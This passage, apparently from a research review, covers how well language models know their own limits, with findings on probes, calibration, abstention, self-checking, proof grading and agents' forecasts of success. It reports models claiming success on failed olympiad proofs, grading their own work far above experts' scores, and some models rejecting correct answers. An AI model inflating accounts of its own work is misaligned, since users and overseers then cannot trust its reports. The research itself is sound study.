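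Training a new probe on the new questions can help distinguish a wrong cue from missing information. If the new probe works, the information was there and the old probe missed it. Both groups found that probes worked reasonably well on the datasets they were trained on, including the word problems on which the trivia probe failed. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also found that the directions learned from their smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to one another. A linear probe can also miss information that a nonlinear one detects. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, reasoning at high effort, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.64 for a linear probe and 0.76 for a nonlinear one.

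Other recent results vary with the subject and the model. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) found that probes transferred well in both directions between school word problems and olympiad mathematics, which fits the idea that the signal is tied to a skill. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a probe's accuracy with a baseline of always guessing the more common outcome. In a Llama model, the probe beat this baseline by 18.9 percentage points on its own dataset and by 15.2 on others. In Gemma and Qwen models, the transferred probes were on average less accurate than the baseline. Part of that loss may come from the cutoff between "right" and "wrong", which can be badly placed for a new dataset even if the probe still ranks the answers well.

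The information does seem to be missing for one kind of error. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, sorted models' wrong answers by how much they depended on the subject's name. They blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Some errors come from a strong association. A model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, for example, because the city often appears alongside his name. Others are closer to guesses about people the model knows nothing about.

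For Llama 3 8B, existing detection methods separated blind guesses from right answers with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but the AUROCs for errors of association were only 0.48 to 0.69. A gap remained when the researchers trained the model to refuse questions of each type while keeping its right answers. It refused 82% of the questions that had led to blind guesses but only 33% of those that had led to errors of association.

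The sorting rule favours this result to some extent, because an error was classed as an error of association only if it depended on the name more than the average right answer did. But these errors also resembled right answers on measurements not used in the sorting. Orgad and colleagues had found something similar on trivia. Their probes had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90 at identifying questions on which a model gave many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 at identifying questions on which it kept giving the same wrong answer.

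Errors of association made up about 1% of Llama's mistakes on the least popular subjects and 29% on the most popular. A probe that works well on obscure subjects could therefore do worse on famous ones simply because the mix of errors differs. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests that truth probes may detect what a model believes, which would also explain why they miss confident misconceptions.

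A successful probe shows only that the information exists inside the model. Self-knowledge also requires the model to use that information, and the six models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested made little use of it when stating their confidence on trivia questions.

### Confidence in a new game

Regent Chess tests models' stated confidence on a game they are unlikely to have seen in training. All the pieces are visible, but from the fourth turn on, each player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece. A player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece, called the Regent. On every turn, the model chooses a move and gives probabilities for which enemy piece is the Regent.

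In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) examined the captures in which a model had assigned a probability of at least 50% to the piece it took. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was right in 1 of these 62 captures (0 of 22 in a first batch of games and 1 of 40 in a second). The other set-ups did better, but on very few captures: 2 of 14 for GPT-5 mini, 7 of 24 for Gemini 3 Flash, 4 of 10 for Gemini 3 Flash with a larger token budget, and 4 of 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

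The Regent may be impossible to find. No predictor that Joshi tried reliably beat a uniform guess once transfers became possible, partly because the opponent program transferred royal status at nearly random times. The study therefore can't show that a model failed to tell its right guesses from its wrong ones. It does show severe overconfidence, since a well-calibrated model would have spread its probabilities over the remaining pieces, giving each about 6% at the start.

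It is less clear that the unfamiliar game caused the overconfidence. Flash-Lite was also the worst calibrated of the 15 models in ConfidenceBench, which uses ordinary questions. Joshi replies that a generally overconfident model would score badly everywhere, whereas 99% of Flash-Lite's excess Brier score came from its high-confidence captures. But the Brier score squares each error, so confident mistakes would dominate it either way. Comparing Flash-Lite's confidence in this game with its confidence in a familiar one would be more informative.

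### Events after training

A model's training text ends at some date, its knowledge cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and told them to write "I don't know" if they didn't know. It estimated each model's cutoff from the date when its answers suddenly got worse. The table shows how often four models declined to answer before and after the last such drop.

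| Model | Declined before | Declined after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.8% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4 | 6.5% | 77.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 12.6% |

All four models declined to answer more often once their knowledge ran out, but two of them still answered most of the questions. GPT-OSS-120B attempted about two-thirds of the questions in the later period, and its answers earned less than 10% of the available marks.

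This restraint doesn't seem to depend on knowing the cutoff date. Grok 4 gave its cutoff as November 2023, a year too early, yet it rarely declined questions about 2024. GPT-OSS-120B put its cutoff two years before its answers got worse. A model may instead be reacting to whether it recalls anything about the event in question. Models also rarely mention a cutoff without prompting. In tests of Chinese fact-checking, *CANDY* (2025) found that models acknowledged their cutoff less than 30% of the time on average.

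Search and supplied documents can provide facts a model lacks, but the model then has to judge them without being able to check them against its own knowledge. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) gave models a short passage containing a false answer and let them use both the passage and their own knowledge. GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer 42.7% of the time for events before its knowledge cutoff and 92.0% of the time for events after it. Relying on the passage is reasonable for a model that knows nothing about an event, and when the passage was true, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 86.9% of the questions about events after the cutoff.

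Another prompt told models to check the passage's reliability, then answer from it or abstain. For events after the cutoff, this prompt eliminated more right answers from true passages than false answers from false ones in all six models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet adopted false answers less often, down from 71.6% to 60.9%, but its accuracy with true passages fell from 71.6% to 56.0%. It became more cautious but no better at telling which passages to doubt.

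The same prompt also led models to abandon correct answers. On 1,139 questions about earlier events that o4-mini had answered correctly without a passage, it adopted false answers 60 percentage points more often with this prompt. The prompt gave the passage priority over the model's own knowledge, so part of the increase comes from following instructions.

### When the news looks invented

Models also make the opposite mistake and dismiss real events as false. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, a journalist from *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, suggested that the journalist had probably seen misinformation. Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google did not make the same mistake.

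The error is one of inference as well as of missing knowledge. For an event after the cutoff, a model will have no memory of it whether or not it happened:

$$\frac{P(\text{no memory} \mid \text{it happened})}{P(\text{no memory} \mid \text{it did not happen})} = 1$$

Having no memory of something is therefore no evidence of whether it is real or invented, and a model without search can conclude only that it doesn't know. A tendency to treat unfamiliar things as invented will help a model on a test like PhantomBench, where everything unfamiliar is invented, but will mislead it about the day's news.

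*Wired* called the answers expected behaviour for systems with old training data. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When they asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the raid, it searched the web and answered correctly. They blame inconsistent decisions about when to search. Deciding to search requires a kind of self-knowledge, since the system has to recognize that its stored information isn't enough. But the failure may not be the language model's own, because companies use separate routing systems that they don't describe. Perplexity said its system had flagged the question as likely fraud.

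A model that doubts too much can look skilled on a test that contains only false claims. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested models on both correct and falsified definitions. The model that rejected the most falsified definitions (96.2%) also rejected 83.7% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 63% of the falsified definitions and 25.4% of the correct ones. If rejecting a falsified definition counts as a hit, $d'$ is about 0.8 for the first model and 1.0 for Opus, so the first model was slightly worse at telling correct definitions from falsified ones, even though it rejected far more of both.

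### Questions with no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. They come from 20 datasets and include questions with missing details, false premises, outdated information or no known answer. For example, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give after a vet prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstains. Asking for the dog's weight would count as abstaining. A small Llama model marked the responses and agreed with human judgements 88% of the time.

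None of the 20 models did well on every set of questions. Recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions that nobody can answer and close to zero on a set of medical questions. Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters performed almost equally well.

The best-known result is that training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average. Kirichenko and colleagues calculated this from two pairs of models, not all 20. They compared DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B with the ordinary chat models they were built from, so the extra training is the main difference within each pair. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable problems, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. More reasoning had a mixed effect on OpenAI's o1.

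Both reasoning models are from early 2025 and much weaker than today's best, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current models. How readily models decline to answer can change a lot between versions, as it did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on AA-Omniscience, though all of that benchmark's questions have answers.

These failures often occur well within a model's ability. Some of the datasets consist of ordinary mathematics and science problems with the information before the final question deleted. Many of the originals were school word problems that models of this size usually solve. The models often made up the missing details and carried on. Their written reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers, which suggests that they sometimes detected that information was missing but didn't act on it.

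Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested that idea on five open reasoning models. They used competition problems made unsolvable, for example by removing a key fact, and prompted the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked enough information. The models abstained on only 17% to 54% of these problems. In some failures, the model invented an answer. In others, it kept reasoning until it ran out of tokens, even after noting that the problem might lack information.

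A probe trained on the models' activations during reasoning distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems more accurately as the reasoning went on, and its final accuracy was above 80% in most of the models. Like a correctness probe, it could have learned a wrong cue, such as awkward wording left by the edits. The group also interrupted the models partway through and asked them to explain why the problem was unanswerable. The models often explained it correctly, but the question had already revealed that the problem was unanswerable, so these explanations are weaker evidence that the models had noticed by themselves.

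Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers monitored the signal during reasoning and steered the model towards abstaining when the signal indicated an unsolvable problem.

| Model | Abstained on unsolvable: before | Abstained on unsolvable: after | Solved the solvable: before | Solved the solvable: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
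| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

Abstention rose by 24 to 53 percentage points, while accuracy on solvable problems fell by less than 3 points. Accuracy would have fallen much more if the models had just become more likely to say "I don't know" to every problem. The models therefore had usable information about which problems were unsolvable, but often failed to use it on their own.

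The same models also abstained less often when the mathematics was harder. On a second set, made from simpler word problems, Qwen3-14B solved 94% of the solvable problems and abstained on 82% of the unsolvable ones. On the competition problems, those figures were 67% and 54%. All five models did worse on both measures on the competition problems. This fits the idea that self-knowledge weakens as ability runs out, but harder problems also need longer reasoning, so a model is more likely to run out of tokens before it can abstain.

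## Can a model find its own mistakes on problems it cannot solve?

A model that answers when it should have declined can still reread its answer and look for mistakes. This is called error detection, and there are good arguments both for and against expecting it to work on problems the model can't solve.

The case against is that checking an answer takes the same knowledge the model lacked when it made the mistake. Suppose a model misremembers the date of an obscure treaty as 1714 instead of 1741. The wrong date doesn't look odd, and the model can compare it only with the memory that produced it, so it will probably accept the date again when it checks.

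A model may be able to find mistakes on problems it cannot solve because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives factorisation as an example. Someone looking for the prime factors of 8,633 might try 23 smaller primes before reaching 89, but checking the answer 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. Someone who didn't know how to find the factors could still detect a wrong answer by multiplying it out.

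### Which answers are easier to check?

Both arguments hold for some tasks. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had open models judge proposed answers to nine kinds of problem. Their main measure, verifier gain, is how much a user would benefit from asking for new answers until the checker accepts one:

$$\text{verifier gain} = \text{share of accepted answers that are right} - \text{share of all answers that are right}$$

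Checking helped most on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics. It helped less on general knowledge and science questions, where judging an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it.

Most of the benefit came from models checking the work of other models. When models checked their own answers, the gain was small on every kind of task, and more accurate models gained no more than less accurate ones. The more accurate models were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

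One possible reason is that newer models already check their work as they go, so the mistakes left in their answers are ones they have already missed once. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Another possible reason is that models prefer familiar reasoning, since they also accepted more wrong answers from other models whose solutions resembled their own.

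The value of a check also depends on how hard the problems are, even if the checker is equally good on all of them. Take a hypothetical checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones.

| Right before checking | Right among accepted answers | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 3 |
| 50% | 60% | 10 |
| 10% | 14% | 4 |

This checker is most useful at the edge of a model's ability. On problems the model almost never solves, an answer the checker accepts is still very likely to be wrong.

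### Self-correction without outside help

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review and revise their own reasoning without outside feedback, such as search results or the output of a program. The models frequently failed to improve, and Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) add in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* that performance often got worse. The lack of outside feedback matters because, as *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) explains, a model that improves after such feedback may not have been able to find the mistake by itself.

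A review can lower a model's accuracy because it can spoil right answers as well as fix wrong ones. If a review fixes a fifth of a model's mistakes and spoils a tenth of its right answers, a model that starts with 80% right ends with 76%, while one that starts with 50% ends with 55%. The same review can therefore raise accuracy on hard problems and lower it on easy ones.

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026), a weaker model fixed a larger share of its mistakes than a stronger one. On 500 mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 was right 66% of the time and corrected 26.8% of its errors, while a DeepSeek model was right 94% of the time and corrected 16.7%. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. This is plausible, but the DeepSeek model made only about 30 errors and corrected about five of them, so the difference in correction rates could easily be due to chance.

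### Harder problems and better-hidden mistakes

Zhou and colleagues provide better evidence on difficulty. They measured each problem's difficulty by the average success rate of 15 models, each attempting it 64 times. The same models then judged a sample of all the responses without being shown the correct answers.

As problems got harder, the models rejected more right answers, but there was no clear trend in how often they caught wrong ones. The models often checked an answer by solving the problem themselves and comparing results. On hard problems their own solutions were often wrong, so they rejected right answers. Mistakes in the models' own solutions appeared in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. This supports the argument that checking needs the same ability as solving, although the result was mostly false alarms rather than missed errors.

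On mathematics problems with success rates between 10% and 30%, accuracy at checking answers levelled off at about 65%, even for the better models. This measure weights right and wrong answers equally, so guessing would score 50%. Most of the models are now old, and Zhou and colleagues found that longer reasoning helped.

Mistakes by stronger models were also harder to find. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, while strong ones built a consistent argument on an early mistake.

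Newer models can find many errors in difficult work. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. About 65% reached the right answer. Eight models then looked for errors in the reasoning without seeing the correct answer. The table shows the results for four of these eight models.

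| Checker | Flawed solutions flagged | Sound solutions flagged | Average accuracy on the two kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 4% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 18% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 46% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97% | 92% | 53% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash found nearly every flawed solution only because it objected to almost every solution. On average, the eight checkers named the exact step where a flawed solution first went wrong 26% of the time. That is a demanding standard, because the human and AI annotators who prepared the labels often disagreed about the step too. Most of the solutions came from other models, and the experiment didn't measure whether each checker could solve the question itself.

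### Failed proofs

A failed proof is a more direct test, because the model has tried the problem and its written argument contains the flaw. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, with four attempts at each. Experts marked the proofs, and the best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42. People who fail at such problems usually know it, but the models almost always claimed success. The exceptions were two attempts by o3 at the same problem, where it wrote that it couldn't produce a rigorous solution.

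Three of the models also graded the proofs, with a marking scheme and a correct solution to refer to. The table compares the scores they gave their own proofs with the experts' scores.

| Model | Experts' score | Model's score for its own proofs |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 15.9 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 18.4 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 |

o3-mini overrated its own proofs by a factor of about 22, the largest inflation in the study. But Claude 3.7 and o3-mini also greatly overrated other models' proofs, so they seem to have been poor judges of proofs in general.

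A model may also fail to report a flaw that it could have found. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one model to check proofs and another to write them. When asked to produce a proof and then assess it, the writer tended to call the proof correct even when the checker easily found flaws. They then rewarded the writer for accurate self-assessment as well as for good proofs, after which it typically identified the real faults in its proofs of problems it hadn't fully solved.

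This is the clearest evidence that a model can recognize failure on a problem beyond its ability. But the paper doesn't report how often the model succeeds at this, and some of its other evidence compares the writer's self-assessments with the verdicts of the checker used to train it. The result also may not carry over to misremembered facts, because spotting a gap in a proof is easier than filling it.

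Models have since become much better at proofs. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra passed seven of ten research-level problems in First Proof, a test whose solutions are unpublished. But a finished proof is still not a reliable sign of success. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an agent of the same name that submitted nine proofs in an earlier round. Referees accepted six with at most minor revisions, rejected two, and judged that one made only partial progress.

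OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, about half of them unverified. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that within days OpenAI had withdrawn three because of a sign error and revised 14. These counts include only the problems found quickly, so they don't give an error rate.

Liu also describes a number theory draft that Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra checked in 12 rounds without finding an error. OSVerify then found one while running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In that system, one agent proposes errors and another tests whether they are real. The newer models may therefore have missed the error because of how they searched, not because they lacked the ability to find it. But Liu helps to develop OSVerify and chose the example, and we can't tell from one success how many false alarms the system raises.

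### Agents that judge their own code

Kaddour and colleagues tested how well models estimate their own chance of success before, during and after a task. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that usually require changes to several files. For each attempt, a second agent running on the same model estimated the probability of success. This agent saw the task and the existing code before the attempt, the work so far during it, and the finished patch (the set of changes to the code) afterwards. It could read files but not run the tests.

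After the work, GPT's average estimate was 73%, while its true success rate was 35%. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini, and 61% and 27% for Claude. The table also includes a review in which a different prompt asked the agent to look for bugs.

| Model | Overconfidence (points): before | After | Bug-finding | AUROC: before | After | Bug-finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 39 | 26 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
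| Gemini 3 Pro | 77 | 55 | 40 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 20 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

In all three models, estimates made before the attempt had a higher AUROC than ordinary reviews of the finished patch, even though the reviewers had more information. None of these differences is statistically significant, and most of the scores are hard to distinguish from chance. GPT's score of 0.62, for example, has a 95% confidence interval from 0.50 to 0.75.

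Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one task, which involved a new dark-mode setting in a web browser, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success before the attempt and warned that it might not know the exact name of a setting. After seeing a patch that looked sensible, the reviewer estimated an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

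The models' estimates of their chance of success fell as they worked, but the lower estimates were mostly no better at separating the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, and its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52. Its confidence fell slightly more on tasks it went on to complete than on those it failed. Gemini was a partial exception, with an AUROC that rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

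The ordinary prompt asked the reviewing agent whether a patch was correct, while the bug-finding prompt told it to search for edge cases, failure modes and gaps before giving an estimate. One patch that failed was a one-line change that added a field to a search. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that another function would still leave the field out of the results, and gave it 25%.

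The prompt reduced overconfidence in every model, but it could have done so just by lowering every estimate. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far estimates fell on successful and failed patches. If the prompt had added information, the estimates should have fallen further on the failed patches.

GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, so the bug-finding prompt did almost nothing except lower them overall. Applying a standard statistical correction to GPT's ordinary estimates reduced its ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on successes and 18 on failures, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. These gaps suggest that the prompt helped these two models tell good patches from bad ones, but neither gap is statistically significant.

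When the three models agreed, they were usually wrong. Before the attempts, they all made the same forecast, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared forecasts were right. Gemini's forecasts gave an average 99% chance of success, but it succeeded on only 22 tasks, so when the models agreed, they had usually all predicted success on a task that Gemini then failed. With the bug-finding prompt, the models agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those.

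The agents succeeded on 22% to 35% of these tasks, which puts the tasks near the hard end of the models' range. The study didn't compare them with easier tasks, so it can't show whether the agents' judgement got worse as tasks approached the limit of their ability.

### Answers presented as the model's own

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. The researchers gave six open models multiple-choice questions, placed each of the four options in turn in either the model's part of the conversation or the user's, and asked how confident the model was that the option was right. An answer therefore counted as the model's own if it appeared in the model's part, even if the model would not have chosen it.

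The models were more confident in answers presented as their own. The difference averaged 26% for confidence expressed in words, from "very low" to "very high", 18 percentage points for confidence stated as a percentage, and 16 for P(True). Individual results ranged from less than 2 points to 46.

Presenting a model's answer as the user's also improved calibration. But three of the four options were always wrong, so anything that lowered confidence in all the options would have improved calibration on this test.

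Bias toward their own work doesn't fully explain why coding agents are overconfident. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini estimate the chance that patches for 25 tasks were correct, and the estimates were too high whichever model had written the patch. GPT's estimates averaged 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's averaged 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's.

Evidence from proof grading is mixed. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that a grader based on o3 made more errors on o3's proofs (28.9%) than on other models' proofs. *QEDBENCH* (2026) found little or no preference for proofs from a grader's own model family after adjusting for proof quality and grader strictness.

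### Confident wrong answers in current models

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, September 2026) audited six leading models using 41 questions about a folder of invented finance and insurance documents. Each model answered every question three times and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. When the folder also contained irrelevant files, the models gave 167 wrong answers with a stated confidence. In 120 of these (72%) the confidence was 80 or more, and in 15 (9%) it was below 50.

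The 72% comes from the original marking program, which rejected some right answers because of their wording, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". It therefore counted some confident right answers as confident mistakes. A provisional rescoring reduced the number of wrong answers, and the share of those with a confidence of 80 or more fell to about 50%. The audit also didn't score abstention, so the models had no incentive to decline to answer.

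Both figures need to be compared with the same share for right answers. On the original marking, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence of 80 or more to all of its right answers and 92% of its wrong ones. Claude Fable 5 did so for 94% of its right answers and 78% of its wrong ones. Accepting only answers with a confidence of 80 or more would have removed 2 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 26 mistakes. The model got 79% of these questions right, so its confidence was a poor guide even on questions it could usually answer.

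## Can a model predict whether it will succeed at long tasks and open problems?

A software repair can take an agent dozens of steps, and an attempt on an open mathematical problem can take weeks. Reviewing the work after it is finished can't save that effort, so a user may need an estimate of success before the work starts or partway through.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines what such an estimate should be. Let $h_t$ be everything the agent has seen and done up to step $t$, and let $Y$ be 1 if it finally succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent's confidence at that step, $c_t$, should be

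$$c_t \approx P(Y = 1 \mid h_t)$$

The prediction target is the final outcome rather than whether the latest step was right, because a long task usually has many routes to a solution and no single correct next step.

### Forecasts before coding tasks

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on models' forecasts of their own success. The first used 1,140 short Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The researchers asked Llama, GPT and Claude models for the probability that they would solve each task in one attempt, and warned them that predicting success and then failing would be a very serious mistake. The models wrote the code in separate conversations. The researchers turned off extended reasoning because a reasoning model could otherwise solve the task before giving its forecast.

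Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Most still discriminated better than chance, meaning they tended to give higher probabilities to the tasks they would solve. More capable models were not reliably better in either respect. Stronger Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones and tended to discriminate better, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend, and most Claude models discriminated less well than several of the other models. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are from late 2025.

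### Contracts that cost money

In the second experiment, a model acted as a contractor and was offered nine programming contracts, one at a time. Each paid $1 for working code and charged $1 for failing code. For each offer, the model stated its probability of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and received the result before the next offer.

Half of the tasks were solvable, so a model that accepted everything or declined everything would earn nothing on average. A perfect predictor would earn 50 cents per contract. The researchers used 512 sequences, one for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks.

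Some models learned from their failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or decisions, despite an instruction in the prompt to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. No model fully corrected itself, and every model's average forecast was still above 50% on the ninth contract.

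The models that earned more did so mainly by becoming more cautious, since their AUROCs rose only slightly or not at all. Suppose a model accepts only the half of the contracts it is most confident about and gets 70% of those right. It earns 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = $0.20 per offer, whereas accepting every contract would have earned nothing. It could do this without learning anything new about which tasks it can solve, just by raising the confidence it requires before accepting.

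Barkan and colleagues also tested whether the decisions followed from the forecasts. For each level of accumulated profit $w$, they looked for a threshold probability $p_T$ above which a model accepted and below which it declined. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all of the decisions. At the threshold, a rational agent should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so the value $u$ that it places on its total profit must satisfy

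$$p_T\,u(w+1) + (1-p_T)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

An agent that cared only about average profit would accept any contract with more than a 50% chance of success. The models generally required a higher chance than that, so a modest fall in confidence could lead them to decline many more offers. The researchers concluded that the models chose approximately rationally given their forecasts, and that their choices were poor because the forecasts were inflated.

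That is a fairly weak standard of rationality. Any threshold between 0 and 1 produces a $u$ that increases with profit, so a model that used thresholds consistently would pass that part of the test. The models also wrote each probability and decision on the same line, which makes the two more likely to agree. A model may set a high threshold because it dislikes losses, or because it has just read a warning about overconfidence and is discounting its own probability estimates.

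The choice of tasks also limits what the contracts can show. The researchers drew on 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They left out the other 676, including those that only some models could solve, where a model would most need to know its own abilities. A model could therefore do well with just a general sense of which tasks are hard.

### Forecasts during software repairs

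In the third experiment, ten models attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes a bug in real software. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or a test. After every call, it estimated the probability that it would succeed, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its fix.

Most models' forecasts didn't improve as the models became familiar with each task, though the researchers had expected them to. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this experiment, became much less overconfident. Final estimates distinguished successes from failures significantly better than estimates made after the first step for only four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and some did worse.

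The Sonnet models' AUROCs rose during the early steps and then fell below where they had started. The models' confidence rose quickly on repairs that would succeed, which at first separated those repairs from the ones that would fail. But confidence in the failing repairs slowly rose too, and the gap closed. The models may have treated the amount of work they had done as evidence of progress. Several of them got better again at telling the two kinds of repair apart when the researchers asked them to reflect on the submitted repair.

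The agents that Kaddour and colleagues studied became less confident as the work went on, and most of them didn't get better at telling successes from failures either. The confidence estimates came from a second agent that watched the work, and the tasks were harder.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* warns that scores for such forecasts can mislead if they pool all steps. For example, if hard tasks take more steps, a model whose confidence falls with every step will seem to predict failure. Barkan and colleagues avoided most of this problem by comparing forecasts made at the same step. Comparing each step with the first also helps separate what a model learned during the work from what it could tell from the task description.

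*Last Step Matters* (2026) tested several kinds of uncertainty signal on long research tasks, in which agents search for information and combine it into an answer. Signals from partway through a task were of limited use for predicting failure. The agents often abandoned one line of search for another, and uncertainty about an abandoned line may have little to do with the final answer.

### One hundred conjectures

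*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on open problems. On August 12, 2026, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. Half had to be little known and half moderately well known. They told the model to choose only open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and to state a probability for each.

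Models of the same family then worked on all 100 until September 1. They could search the web, run computations and use other copies of the model as researchers and reviewers. A solution counted only after a separate copy had checked it. The team also had the solutions formalized in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

The main analysis excluded thirteen conjectures. Eight already had solutions when the model gave its probabilities, and five had faulty statements. The model gave correct but worthless answers to two of those five. One of these two statements allowed a parameter to be zero, which made the central equation true of every function.

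The probabilities for the other 87 add up to about 54 expected solutions. The model found nine.

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average probability | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |
| All | 87 | 61.7% | 9 | 10.3% |

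The model was overconfident by at least 45 points in every band. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. A forecaster who knew the overall success rate and always answered 10% would have scored 0.093.

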